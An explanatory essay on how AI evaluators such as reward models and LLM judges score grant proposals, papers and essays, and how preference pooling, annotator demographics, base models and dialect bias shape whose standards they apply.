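# Whose standards AI evaluators apply when they are used in new countries and institutions

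## What AI evaluators do and where they are used

An AI evaluator is a model that scores, ranks, accepts or rejects submitted work, such as school essays, research papers, grant proposals and job applications. Institutions adopt these models mainly because they receive more submissions than people are willing to read. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that AAAI, a large annual AI conference, received more than 30,000 initial submissions for 2026, about twice as many as for 2025. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder. UKRI assesses nearly twice as many competitive applications as it did in 2017, and its award rate has fallen from 36% to 19%.

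Every evaluator applies some standard of good work, often drawn from the documents and ratings of a few well-resourced institutions, most of them English-speaking. These institutions are the incumbents, and their usual format and manner of writing is the house style. A market is any country, language community or sector in which someone uses the evaluator. An evaluator built on the house style may be used in a market where people write and argue differently.

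### Three kinds of evaluator

The most direct way to build an evaluator is to collect old submissions, together with the scores people gave them, and train a language model to predict the score from the text. Developers usually do this by "fine-tuning", which means taking a model that has already learned from a large body of text and training it further on the scored examples. The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large Spanish charity that funds biomedical research in Spain and Portugal, screens proposals with three language models for biomedical text, fine-tuned on the full proposals from earlier calls and the scores peer reviewers had given them (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024, *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*). Essay scoring has followed the same principle since the late 1990s, when the Educational Testing Service began using its e-rater program,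 built from human-scored essays, alongside a human reader on the GMAT, a business-school admission test.

A reward model learns from comparisons instead. People choose between two answers to the same request, and their recorded choices are called preference data. Training adjusts the model until it usually scores the preferred answer higher. Companies mostly use reward models to train other models. A chatbot produces answers, the reward model scores them, and further training shifts the chatbot towards the answers that scored well. A reward model therefore seldom grades an applicant's proposal directly, but the preferences it learned from influence the chatbots that do.

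An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, prompted to grade or compare texts. The user does not have to train anything. Thorne and colleagues gave one such model a task description, UKRI's official review guidelines, the funding call and the whole proposal, and asked for a score from 1 to 6 with comments to justify it. A prompt can also contain much less. To test whether a file's name alone can shift a score, Popov (2026, *Same Text, Different Filename*) asked three current models to rate "quality of writing" from 0 to 10 and return only the number. The prompt did not define quality, so any standard behind the number came from the models' training.

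The owner of a fine-tuned scorer has to collect new ratings and retrain it to change the standard it applies, while the owner of an LLM judge can rewrite its instructions in an afternoon. However, the new instructions may not outweigh what the model learned before.

### From submission to decision

Software first converts the submission into a form the model can process, and this step can lose information. The organisers of AAAI-26 converted each PDF into marked-up text and gave their model both versions, but survey respondents still complained that it misread some equations and tables.

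The model then produces a number, a category, a ranking or written comments. A score is meant to measure a quality, called the construct, such as scientific merit. Nobody can observe merit directly, so developers train or check the evaluator against human ratings of the same work, called reference labels. These ratings may not match the construct. At la Caixa, the label is the score from a remote round of peer review, on a scale from 1 to 8. In the foundation's 2020 call, proposals that went on to interviews moved an average of 3.79 places out of 12 between the remote ranking and the panel's ranking. This suggests that even a scorer that reproduced the remote scores perfectly would often disagree with the foundation's own panels.

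Next, a rule turns the output into an action. For its 2023 call, la Caixa sorted past proposals into three classes, the lowest for scores below 5.54, and flagged a new proposal only if all three models placed it in that class. A person may then check the result. At la Caixa, two people read each flagged proposal, and if either has a reasonable doubt, it goes on to peer review. Whether a tool advises or decides depends much more on the rule and the check than on the model.

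### Documented uses in 2025 and 2026

Most known uses are advisory, at least by the organisations' own account. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another large AI meeting, used its tool to comment on reviews, while people still assessed the papers. Zou (2024), in *Assisting ICLR 2025 reviewers with feedback*, announced on the conference's behalf that reviewers would get optional suggestions, which would play no part in acceptance decisions. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, ran the scheme as a randomised trial. Their system, built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, looked for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and rude remarks. It commented on 18,946 reviews, and reviewers revised 26.6% of them, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with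 at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8% for the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant.

AAAI went further and had a model review the papers themselves. AAAI (2025) promised in advance that the model would give no numerical ratings and that nobody would use its output to automate accept or reject decisions. Each of the 22,977 papers in full review then received one clearly labelled AI review beside at least two human ones, and the senior committee members who chose which papers advanced could read all of them. Among the reviewers and committee members who answered a voluntary survey, 13.8% said that the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper, and 55.6% said that it had not. For the stage that judged a paper's significance, the model could search the web but was instructed to cite only published work at relevant venues. With that instruction, the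 organisers guarded against junk citations and also wrote into the prompt an institutional norm about how authors should write, organise and support a good submission.

Reviewers also use chatbots on their own initiative, outside the official pilots. In a survey by the publisher Frontiers, cited in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), 53% of reviewers said they used AI. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a detector labelled 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026, or 21%, as AI-generated. ICLR allowed reviewers to write with such tools, while NeurIPS 2025, a comparable conference, prohibited it. Bans are hard to enforce. ICML 2026, a third large conference, rejected 497 papers without review after it flagged about 1% of its reviews for breaking a no-LLM rule that the reviewers had accepted.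 When a person submits a rating that a model may have produced, it is hard to tell whether the model advised the reviewer or made the decision.

Economics journals have adopted a commercial tool, Refine (Refine.ink), which searches papers for technical errors. The American Economic Association limits it to papers that have received, or are close to receiving, an invitation to revise and resubmit (Rousseau, 2026, *Annual Elections and Other Announcements*). The association's journals will not use it to judge a paper's importance or to screen submissions in bulk, and authors choose which suggestions to follow. The Econometric Society is a second partner, according to Refine's announcement, relayed in Marginal Revolution's *Solve for the (Refine) equilibrium* (2026). Ben Golub, one of the tool's creators, said that it found problems in at least a third of papers that had already been through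 referees at top journals, according to Marginal Revolution's *Is AI currently helping economic research?* (2026). Referees at the American Economic Review, the association's flagship journal, must still base their reports on their own reading and disclose any use of AI.

Of these cases, la Caixa's comes closest to having a model make the decision. The figures for its 2022 trial and 2023 call come from Carbonell Cortés and colleagues, those for 2025 from Nature's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, and those for 2026 from CaixaResearch's *Results of the Call*.

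| Call | Proposals | Models flagged | People reinstated | Removed before peer review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (parallel trial) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 0 |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 |
| 2026 | 800 | – | – | 78 |

Reviewers overruled the models on about a quarter of the flags in the trial and on more than a third in 2023 and 2025, so the human check matters. But Carbonell Cortés and colleagues concede that these reviewers make only a shallow evaluation and have an incentive to accept the algorithm's recommendation. The foundation also picks them from earlier selection committees because they know what kind of project usually wins, so they share much of the standard that the models learned.

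The "la Caixa" Foundation's *2027 Call* (2026) bars researchers whose proposals were rejected at this stage in 2026 from leading a proposal in 2027. It also requires applications to be in English and peer reviewers to work outside Spain and Portugal. There are good reasons to use outside reviewers, such as avoiding conflicts of interest, but it means that la Caixa retrains its models every year on the latest scores from scientists who work outside the two countries where the applicants are based.

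Only the 2022 trial could reveal wrongful rejections, because every flagged proposal also went through ordinary peer review. In the one case found, the models flagged a project and two reviewers agreed to discard it, but it won funding in the real competition. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues note that its description differed a good deal from those that normally succeed in the call, and that some peer reviewers had thought its impact too local. Nobody can count such errors in the live rounds, because removed proposals never go to peer review.

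Other funders are still testing AI evaluators or refusing to use them. Stanford's *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* reports that a funding programme at the university ran AI rankings in parallel with its 2025–2026 shortlisting and estimated that they cost roughly $200, compared with about $3,000 for its standard process. UKRI bars its reviewers from using generative AI but, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*, is opening data on up to 2,000 proposals to test whether the technology could reduce the workload. The US National Institutes of Health and the Australian Research Council had prohibited generative AI in peer review by the time la Caixa described its system.

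### A scorer from country A in country B

All of these institutions use their tools on their own applicants. An invented case can help show what changes when an evaluator is used in another country.

Suppose a research funder in country A trains a scorer on the proposals from its past awards and the scores its panels gave them. Proposals in A state on the first page what the project will show, then support that claim with statistics. A funder in country B, short of reviewers, buys the scorer and applies it unchanged to its own applicants, a step that scholars of algorithmic fairness call the portability trap. Most proposals in B open with the local context: who lives in the district, what they have tried, and what went wrong. The claim comes later, supported by field records and testimony. Panels in B expect this and tend to find a proposal careless if it skips the context. A minority of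 applicants in B write the way people do in A.

One proposal from B, for example, is about village wells. It begins with the history of a valley, then turns to a local engineer's logbooks and interviews with the families who share the pumps. On page four, it argues that shared maintenance keeps a well working longer than a new pump does. The cover page names a small regional college. The scorer gives the proposal a low mark, and the applicant objects.

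### Three different complaints

The applicant may mean that the scorer misread the proposal. The conversion software may have garbled the logbook tables, or the model may have missed a claim on page four. Panels in both A and B would call that an error, and better software might fix it. Such errors do occur. When Thorne and colleagues planted defects in six British proposals, their LLM reviewers readily noticed a poor fit with the funding call but largely missed flaws in clarity. At AAAI-26, 49.4% of the reviewers and committee members surveyed agreed that the AI review had overlooked points that a human would likely have caught.

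The scorer may also have understood the claim and the evidence correctly and marked the proposal down because A's panels would have done so. The score is then an accurate prediction of A's judgment. A more capable model would not help and could make things worse, since it would reproduce the preferences of A's panels more faithfully. The disagreement is over whose standard should apply in B, and checking scores against A's reference labels cannot settle it. La Caixa's rejected winner, with its unusual description and "too local" impact, may be an example, although one case cannot show what the models responded to.

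The proposal may also have lost marks because it did not come from a famous university, and not because of the valley and the logbooks. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, tested for this effect between December 2024 and February 2025. They submitted ten journal articles to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini many times, changing only the author's name and university. Papers with a low-prestige affiliation received lower quality scores in every field. This shows that the effect can occur, but the model is small and now old, and all four universities were American, so the study does not show how large the effect would be for B's regional college today. The obvious remedy is to hide the sender, as La Caixa already does by giving its models no personal or organisational information about applicants. Hiding the college's name would not help, however, if the proposal lost marks because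 it opened with a valley.

B's funder could start to tell these apart by experiment. It could put a famous university on the cover page, change nothing else and see whether the mark rises. It could then restore the college's name and move the claim to page one, keeping the logbooks and the interviews. A higher mark after the second change would still be ambiguous. The scorer may have missed the claim on page four, perhaps because proposals in A never put one there, or it may have detected the claim and penalised the order. With an LLM judge, the funder could at least ask for a summary of the original proposal and check whether it includes the claim. It couldn't do this with a fine-tuned scorer like la Caixa's, which returns only a class and a probability.

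## How preference data sets an evaluator's standard

If the scorer marked the well proposal down for opening with a description of a valley, it learned to do so from somebody's judgments. This learning is easiest to see in reward models, because only a short formula lies between people's choices and the score. Reward models also matter to funders who never buy one, because they help train the chatbots used as LLM judges.

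### From choices to a reward

Annotators, usually paid contractors, make the comparisons by reading two or more answers written by language models to the same request. The reward model is a language model modified to return a single number for a text.

The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gives it in the form that reward models use. If r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of two answers to the same request, the probability that an annotator picks the first is

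P = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

P depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it. P is 0.5 when the rewards are equal, 0.73 when the first is higher by 1, and 0.88 when it is higher by 2. Solving for the gap gives r₁ − r₂ = ln(P / (1 − P)). Training changes the model's weights to make the recorded choices more probable. When many people have judged the same pair, the best-fitting gap makes P equal to the share who picked the first text.

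The formula does not identify the annotator. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) states the assumptions behind this: the developer draws annotators at random from one population, each text has a utility value, and annotators depart from that value only through a random personal bias. The effect of this bias follows the same distribution for every request and every pair. Under these assumptions, a reader from B who wants the context first is indistinguishable from a reader from A who made a mistake.

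Suppose a developer writes two summaries of the well proposal that differ only in how they open. One starts with the claim about shared maintenance and the other with the valley. Of the annotators who compare them, 80% come from A and pick the claim-first version with probability 0.9. The other 20% come from B and pick it with probability 0.2. Overall, annotators choose the claim-first version with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, so the fitted gap is ln(0.76/0.24), or about 1.15 in its favour.

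| Whose choices the developer records | Share choosing claim-first | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| A's annotators only | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| B's annotators only | 0.20 | −1.39 |
| The pool, every choice | 0.76 | 1.15 |
| The pool, majority of five per pair | 0.91 | 2.27 |

A negative gap means the context-first version gets the higher reward, so a model trained only on the preferences of B's annotators would rank context-first above claim-first. The pooled model gives claim-first the higher reward, so an evaluator that picks the text with the higher reward will pick claim-first every time, rather than 76% of the time. It will never pick the context-first version, which a reader from B would choose in four cases out of five.

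Collecting more data from the same mix of annotators does not help, because even with a million choices the share choosing claim-first would still converge on 0.76. With equal numbers from each country the share is 0.55, and claim-first still wins because A's annotators are closer to unanimous than B's. The order would reverse only if B's annotators made up more than about 57% of the pool, and the model would then rank every such pair against the preference of A's majority.

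The size of the gap preserves some of the dissent. A context-first proposal with clearly better evidence might overcome a handicap of 1.15 but not one of 2.20. But handicaps can add up. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes annotators who split 60 to 40 between direct answers and answers with careful caveats, and points out that someone in the minority on formality, detail and style gets a poor fit on all three. If the gaps are additive, a proposal that breaks three of A's conventions, each worth 1.15, starts about 3.5 behind.

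Training a chatbot against the reward model strengthens the preference further. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard result that training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(β × reward) and then rescales. A larger β lets the chatbot move further from its starting point. If a chatbot opened with the claim half the time before training and the reward gap is 1.15, it will do so 76% of the time after training with β at 1, and 97% of the time with β at 3.

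There is some reason to expect that a chatbot that writes this way also grades this way. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that GPT-4, when used as an annotator, tends to favour its own answers and those of models trained to resemble it.

### What happens to disagreement

In theory, then, reward models should at least give a disputed pair a smaller gap than an agreed one. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that, on real annotations, they gave much the same gaps to pairs on which annotators disagreed as to pairs on which they largely agreed, even when the training data included every annotator's label. A model can therefore favor one annotator's choice as strongly as if the other's label had never been collected.

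Developers often remove the disagreement before training starts, for example by majority vote, as in the last row of the table. If the developer draws five annotators from the pool for each pair and records only the majority's choice, claim-first wins about 91% of the time. The gap rises to 2.27, slightly more than A's annotators would have produced on their own, so the result is slightly worse for B than if its annotators had not taken part.

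HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, uses a different filter that tends to have a similar effect. Three to five annotators rated each pair on a scale from −3 to 3. Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those differed by more than two points. If four annotators from A had given the claim-first summary 2 points and one from B had given it −2, this filter would have dropped the rating from B before any from A. Wang and colleagues released the pairs whose average rounded to zero but did not train reward models on them. The finished dataset has very high agreement (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), which they attribute partly to the filtering.

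A fair defence of such filters is that some disagreement is error. Wang and colleagues say that a wide split suggests a task that was "overly subjective" or annotators who missed something important. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) goes further, arguing that some recorded choices reflect no preference at all, because the annotator had none and had to click on something. But *Hidden Consensus* (2026) draws on research showing that disagreement can also come from ambiguous wording or from people's differing values. The ratings alone are not enough to identify the cause, since a careless annotator and a careful one from B both enter −2. HelpSteer3's annotators also wrote a sentence or two to justify each choice, which would be a better guide to why they disagreed.

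Other designs keep the disagreement. For example, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) predicts a spread as well as a mean, and *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) trains reward models for sub-communities.

### Who the annotators are

How much this matters in practice depends on who made the comparisons. HH, an early public dataset that Anthropic released in 2022, contains 169,352 comparisons by just 115 annotators, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026). Only one annotator judged each prompt, so the data can't show where a second annotator would have disagreed.

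HelpSteer3 has a much broader pool of more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions, but they are spread very unevenly across its four parts. In the General part, which supplies 46% of the samples, 57.3% of annotators were in the United States, 16.9% in Britain and 10.8% in Canada, for a total of 85%. India had 2.8%. In the part for computer code, 19.9% were in India and 15.4% in Egypt. Kenya and Nigeria appear only in the Multilingual part, with 0.6% each, and its 13 languages include neither Swahili nor Hausa. A developer could truthfully advertise preferences from 77 countries and regions even though the standard for ordinary English prose came mostly from three rich countries.

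The annotators followed written guidelines as well as their own taste. For code, the guidelines asked them to check for enough explanatory comments and for "established coding styles", for which the paper cites Google's style guide. An established company's house style thus entered the data as an instruction, and would have wherever the annotators lived. The contractor may also have affected the ratings. Annotators hired through Scale AI mostly gave firm verdicts, while those hired through Translated, who did the multilingual work, clustered around "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suspect that the two firms train annotators differently, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier. If the firms are the cause, preferences in other languages look weaker than they are.

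In late 2023, researchers at Oxford and elsewhere recruited 1,500 English-speaking people born in 75 countries to find out what a wider pool of raters would change (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers on a sliding scale, with no guidelines on what a good answer was. The models are long out of date, but the results about people are still relevant. The models' rankings varied with the raters' region. Compared with its overall position, Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa, while Llama-7B ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. The exact places mean little, because most regions contained only a few countries and samples of 100 people were noisy.

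Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting one group choose a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew up to 100 people from the American sample, picked the model those people rated highest on average, and measured how well everybody else liked it. Choosing by one group's ratings tended to leave people outside the group worse off. All-white panels appeared to choose better than representative ones for the population as a whole, but worse for its non-white members. This is the pooling problem in real ratings, and it shows that a good average score does not guarantee that a model serves a minority well. No model pleased everyone. When American participants were shown the most popular model and three others, they picked the most popular one at most 45% of the time.

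If the general pool is unsuitable, a developer can ask local people. *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, with 31,700 answers that native speakers rated from 1 to 10 for cultural fit, and trained several mid-sized models on the best and worst answers to each question. This data improved the models' cultural awareness more than generic preference data 3 to 17 times its size. For example, the average score of Google's Gemma2-9B rose from 6.49 to 6.89 on the Chinese questions and from 5.33 to 5.84 on the Arabic ones.

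Guo and colleagues conclude that models that start stronger gain more. On the Chinese questions, Mistral-7B started low and barely improved, from 3.53 to 3.61. But Llama3.1-8B started almost as low, at 3.78, and rose to 4.88, the largest gain of all, so a weak start does not rule out improvement.

The result is encouraging for a funder in B, which could probably afford a few thousand ratings. But very few people represented each culture. The main raters were two Chinese, two Arabic and five Japanese speakers. A second group rated 75 questions per culture and agreed with them closely, but only one person in that group rated the Arab questions. The Arab world has more than twenty countries, and agreement among three people about etiquette does not establish what a grant panel in any of them expects.

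### Which texts annotators get to compare

The choice of texts matters as well as the choice of people, because when there are more than two texts, the ranking produced from pooled preferences depends on which texts are in the set. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that Bradley-Terry training on preferences pooled from different people ranks texts by Borda count, the average probability that people prefer a text to the others in the set. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) traces this equivalence back through a century of work on ranking from paired comparisons.

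Suppose annotators rank three versions of the well summary: claim-first, context-first, and a hybrid that gives a paragraph on the valley and then the claim. 60% rank them claim-first, hybrid, context-first, and 40% rank them hybrid, context-first, claim-first. Each version's count is its average probability of beating the other two. Claim-first beats each rival with probability 0.6, so its count is 0.6. The hybrid beats claim-first with probability 0.4 and context-first with certainty, so its count is 0.7. Context-first gets 0.2. The hybrid wins, although 60% of annotators prefer claim-first to it. If the last-place context-first version is removed, claim-first wins instead, even though no annotator has changed their opinion.

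The texts that a developer has annotators compare can therefore decide the standard, and a language model usually writes those texts. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, found that this hides much of what people disagree about. They used the polling firm YouGov to survey 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each prompt, participants chose among a default answer from Llama and three other model answers, which the researchers had curated to differ in values, for example between secular and traditional or between self-expression and security. People's choices varied widely within every country, whereas the English answers that 21 language models gave to the same prompts were almost all secular and self-expressive. Those answers matched only 41% of people's preference scores. When the researchers sampled sets of four answers from one model (annotators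 usually see four at most), 60 to 80% of the sets contained no traditional answer or no security-minded one.

Their example is a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people want an answer that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. If all four candidates are secular, a religious annotator can still pick one, perhaps the warmest or the shortest, and the dataset records a preference for warmth or brevity. Adding annotators cannot fix this, because in the formula only the gap between two rewards affects the predicted choice, and whatever two texts share cancels out of that gap. If every candidate summary opens with the claim, no number of votes from B's annotators can show that they would rather read about the valley first.

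To test the effect on training, Zhang and colleagues used PRISM's prompts to try to teach models each of the four values. When candidate answers were sampled in the ordinary way, the fine-tuned models beat the originals about half the time, no better than chance. The same happened when the candidates were PRISM's own answers, which came from 21 different models. When the researchers instead asked a single model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", the win rate rose to roughly 70–90%. A judge built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, not people, chose the preferred answers and scored the results. Because every condition used the same judge, the experiment is a fair comparison of the candidates, but it does not show that the trained models would satisfy the human groups concerned.

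The team used the method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, with 66% of the comparisons in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which makes disagreement more visible than it was in HH or PRISM. However, asking for diverse values would not automatically produce diverse ways of organising a proposal, so a developer who wanted to learn B's preference about order would have to ask for different orders.

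### What the model brings from earlier training

A reward model will score a context-first proposal even if the comparisons it was trained on contain no evidence about context-first writing. Part of that score comes from the language model it was built on. Christian and colleagues studied ten leading open reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They prompted each for the greatest thing ever, in one word, and recorded the reward for every word (strictly, every token) in its vocabulary. Two of the models had been trained by the same developer on the same preference data, but the Llama-based one gave its highest reward to versions of "Freedom" and the Gemma-based one to versions of "Love".

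The team put 54 such questions to the models, half about the best of something and half about the worst. On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. The pattern reversed on the negative questions, which is consistent with a difference in values between the two families. The team then trained its own pairs of models with identical data and settings. The gap between the families narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the others after that many. HelpSteer3, by comparison, has about 40,000 samples. One-word answers are very different from grant proposals, but the experiment isolates the effect of the base model well.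 Two funders could buy the same ratings and still apply different standards because they trained on different base models.

So the base models' training data matters. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to tag 5.6 million training examples for cultural content, such as customs, local foods or value disputes. Each training stage is represented here by the main public dataset they examined for it.

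| Stage of training | Dataset | Share tagged as cultural |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on general text | CulturaX | 65% |
| Fine-tuning on instructions | Dolci | 12% |
| Preference training | UltraFeedback | 18% |
| Reasoning | OpenThoughts | 0.8% |

The share rises between fine-tuning and preference training, although Sahu and colleagues describe a consistent decline. The drop after pretraining is also smaller than it looks. They sampled 100,000 English documents from CulturaX and 10,000 from each other language, which gives small languages far more weight than they have in the full collection. They also tagged whole CulturaX documents but only the prompts in the later datasets. Much of the remaining drop comes from subject matter, since mathematics makes up about 42% of the tagged Dolci examples. But the change in subjects does not explain all of it, because the share also falls within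 the humanities and arts, from 88% to 49% and then 36%.

For institutional work, 26.8% of examples about academic writing and 17.8% of those about job applications counted as cultural. These figures measure how often culture comes up, not whether anyone taught the model to accept a second way of writing. A request for help with an essay on a local festival would count as cultural even if the only acceptable answer were an American-style five-paragraph essay. People who tagged a sample by hand also often disagreed about what was cultural. In UltraFeedback, the dataset for preference training, GPT-4 supplied the preferences, so no human annotator chose between the answers.

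### Whose opinions the finished models match

Another approach is to test the finished reward model instead of examining its training data. Elle gave seven open reward models multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, converted the rewards for the possible answers into percentages, and compared these with the real answers of 60 demographic groups. The models most closely matched people from the American South who had less formal education. How well they matched people overall varied considerably, but they ranked the groups similarly by closeness of match, with an average rank correlation of 0.67.

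That is not the group we would expect if elite institutions were exporting their standards, which is a reason to be wary of inferring a model's opinions from where its annotators live. The result may also be partly an artefact. A reward model that scores the answers about equally spreads its percentages evenly over them, and would then look most like whichever group is most divided. All the groups were American, so the comparison can't be extended to other countries. Elle published in October 2025, but most of the data date from the third quarter of 2024.

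Elle also tried a simple remedy, telling the model whose standpoint to take. The prompts described a person from the target group, told the model to answer as one, or included a survey answer that revealed group membership. The effect sizes were tiny, between 0.064 and 0.148, and in most cases the models matched the target group better with no such prompt. B's funder should therefore expect little from writing "judge this as a reviewer in B would" above a proposal and passing it to a reward model of that generation. The result does not carry over directly to LLM judges, which, unlike these reward models, are built to follow instructions.

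Prompts can affect reward models' scores too. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) found that one large model, INF-ORM-70B, ranked an acceptable action above an unacceptable one in 39% of everyday moral cases when the prompt was a fixed, vague question, and in 99.6% when the prompt stated the task. The model evidently had the relevant knowledge but did not apply it reliably without a clear task. Stating the criterion may have more effect than naming a nationality, although neither study compared them directly.

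A buyer cannot rely on leaderboards either. Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared 24 models' scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, with their behaviour on stereotypes. Models with higher scores tended to stereotype less about race (correlation 0.56) and religion (0.52) but, if anything, more about gender (−0.37). Elle also cites separate evidence of bias against dialects, including African American Language.

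### From chatbot answers to proposals

Nearly all of this evidence concerns chatbot answers. PRISM's models were instructed to keep their answers to 50 words, and CARE's questions are about customs and sayings. None of these datasets consists of submissions that an institution went on to accept or reject. People who like a short answer about travel may want something quite different from a twenty-page proposal, and a professional reviewer has training and official criteria that a paid annotator lacks. Pooling still has the same effect on a scorer like la Caixa's, which is fitted to past scores instead of comparisons and will also tend towards the average of its reviewers. If 80% of them would give the well proposal 7 out of 8 and 20% would give it 3, the best single prediction is 6.2, even though no reviewer would give that score. A funder cannot learn from chatbot data how much real panels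 in different countries would differ.

Country also predicts a person's norms only roughly. In each of the five countries Zhang and colleagues surveyed, a sizeable share of people fell on each side of both value scales. Institutional norms may divide people along other lines. An economist in B who trained in A might open with the claim, while a public-health worker in A who writes for village councils might open with the valley. In the worked example, one in five of B's annotators picked the claim-first summary, but a separate model fitted only to B's ratings would score the other summary higher every time.

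## How evaluators treat dialects and regional Englishes

The two summaries of the well proposal differed only in how they opened. Real submissions from B may also be written in a different variety of English, and an evaluator may give the same content a lower score because of it. Most research on this compares Standard American English with African American Vernacular English (AAVE), which many Black Americans speak. Some researchers call it African American English or African American Language. AAVE has its own consistent rules. For example, speakers can leave out "is" ("he at home") and use "be" for habits ("he be driving").

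### The matched-guise method

The psychologist Wallace Lambert and colleagues introduced the matched-guise method in 1960 to find out what people think of a language without asking them directly. Listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects, often made by one bilingual speaker, and rate the speaker's character. If the voice and the content are the same, any difference in the ratings must come from the language.

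Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to text in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They took 2,019 tweets in AAVE, each with a translation into Standard American English. One tweet starts "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation starts "I am so happy when I wake up". They placed each version in a prompt such as "a person who says [tweet] tends to be", then measured the probability the model assigned to "intelligent", "lazy" and other adjectives as the next word. The prompts never mention race. This is a matched-text test, an experiment that changes one feature of a submission and holds the content fixed.

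The team also asked the same models directly about African Americans. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives for the group, but only negative ones for people who wrote in AAVE. To measure the effect of training on human preferences, the team compared GPT-3, which did not have this training, with GPT-3.5, which did. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the adjectives for African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05. For AAVE writers it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that was not statistically significant. Larger models processed AAVE better than smaller ones but associated it with worse traits.

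Hofmann and colleagues tested whether the models responded badly to any unusual English, using Appalachian English and text with random errors, and found that neither explained the result. Their models are now only of historical interest, but their method is still standard. The lesson for auditors is still that a model's statements about a group are a poor guide to how it will judge the group's writing.

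### Professional tone in 19 newer models

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) reports a similar test, run between January and March 2026 on 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. Each model read a short text in either African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or Standard American English and answered yes-or-no questions about it. The gap is the share of yes answers for AAVE minus the share for Standard American English. If a model rated 90% of the standard texts professional in tone, a gap of −0.774 would mean it rated about 13% of the AAVE versions professional.

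| Question | Average gap | Models with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −0.774 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −0.688 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | −0.305 | 14 of 19 |
| Intelligent | −0.179 | 11 of 19 |
| Self-disciplined | −0.148 | 9 of 19 |

Names had a different effect. When Törnberg inserted first names into short biographies, all 19 models rated people with Arab names as more hireable than people with White names (a gap of 0.076). On average, the models also rated people with Black names above those with White names (0.031). Törnberg suggests that developers have trained against name-based discrimination because it is the easiest kind to audit. An employer who tested an evaluator only by swapping names could conclude that it slightly favoured minority applicants, and would miss a much larger penalty for dialect.

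Törnberg wrote 35 pairs of texts, but these figures come from only the 15 pairs that were self-introductions. The other 20 were messages used to measure anger and toxicity. Each model answered each question 50 times, which gives a precise measure of its answers on those 15 pairs but doesn't show how it would judge other texts. The AAVE versions also came from applying a list of known features to the text, rather than from people writing as they normally would.

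"Professional tone" also depends partly on register, the level of formality that people choose for an occasion. Törnberg argues that the penalty for AAVE has no linguistic basis, because AAVE is fully rule-governed. That answers the charge that AAVE is bad grammar, but "ain't" is informal in any variety of English, and American offices do by convention expect Standard English. A model's judgment that a text is unprofessional may therefore accurately reflect the convention, which leaves the dispute over whether the convention should count.

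The table partly fits this reading, since the gap is largest for the question about the writing and smaller for the questions about the writer. But register can't justify those smaller gaps, because writing informally does not make someone less intelligent. A third version of each text, in casual Standard English, would have helped separate dialect from informality.

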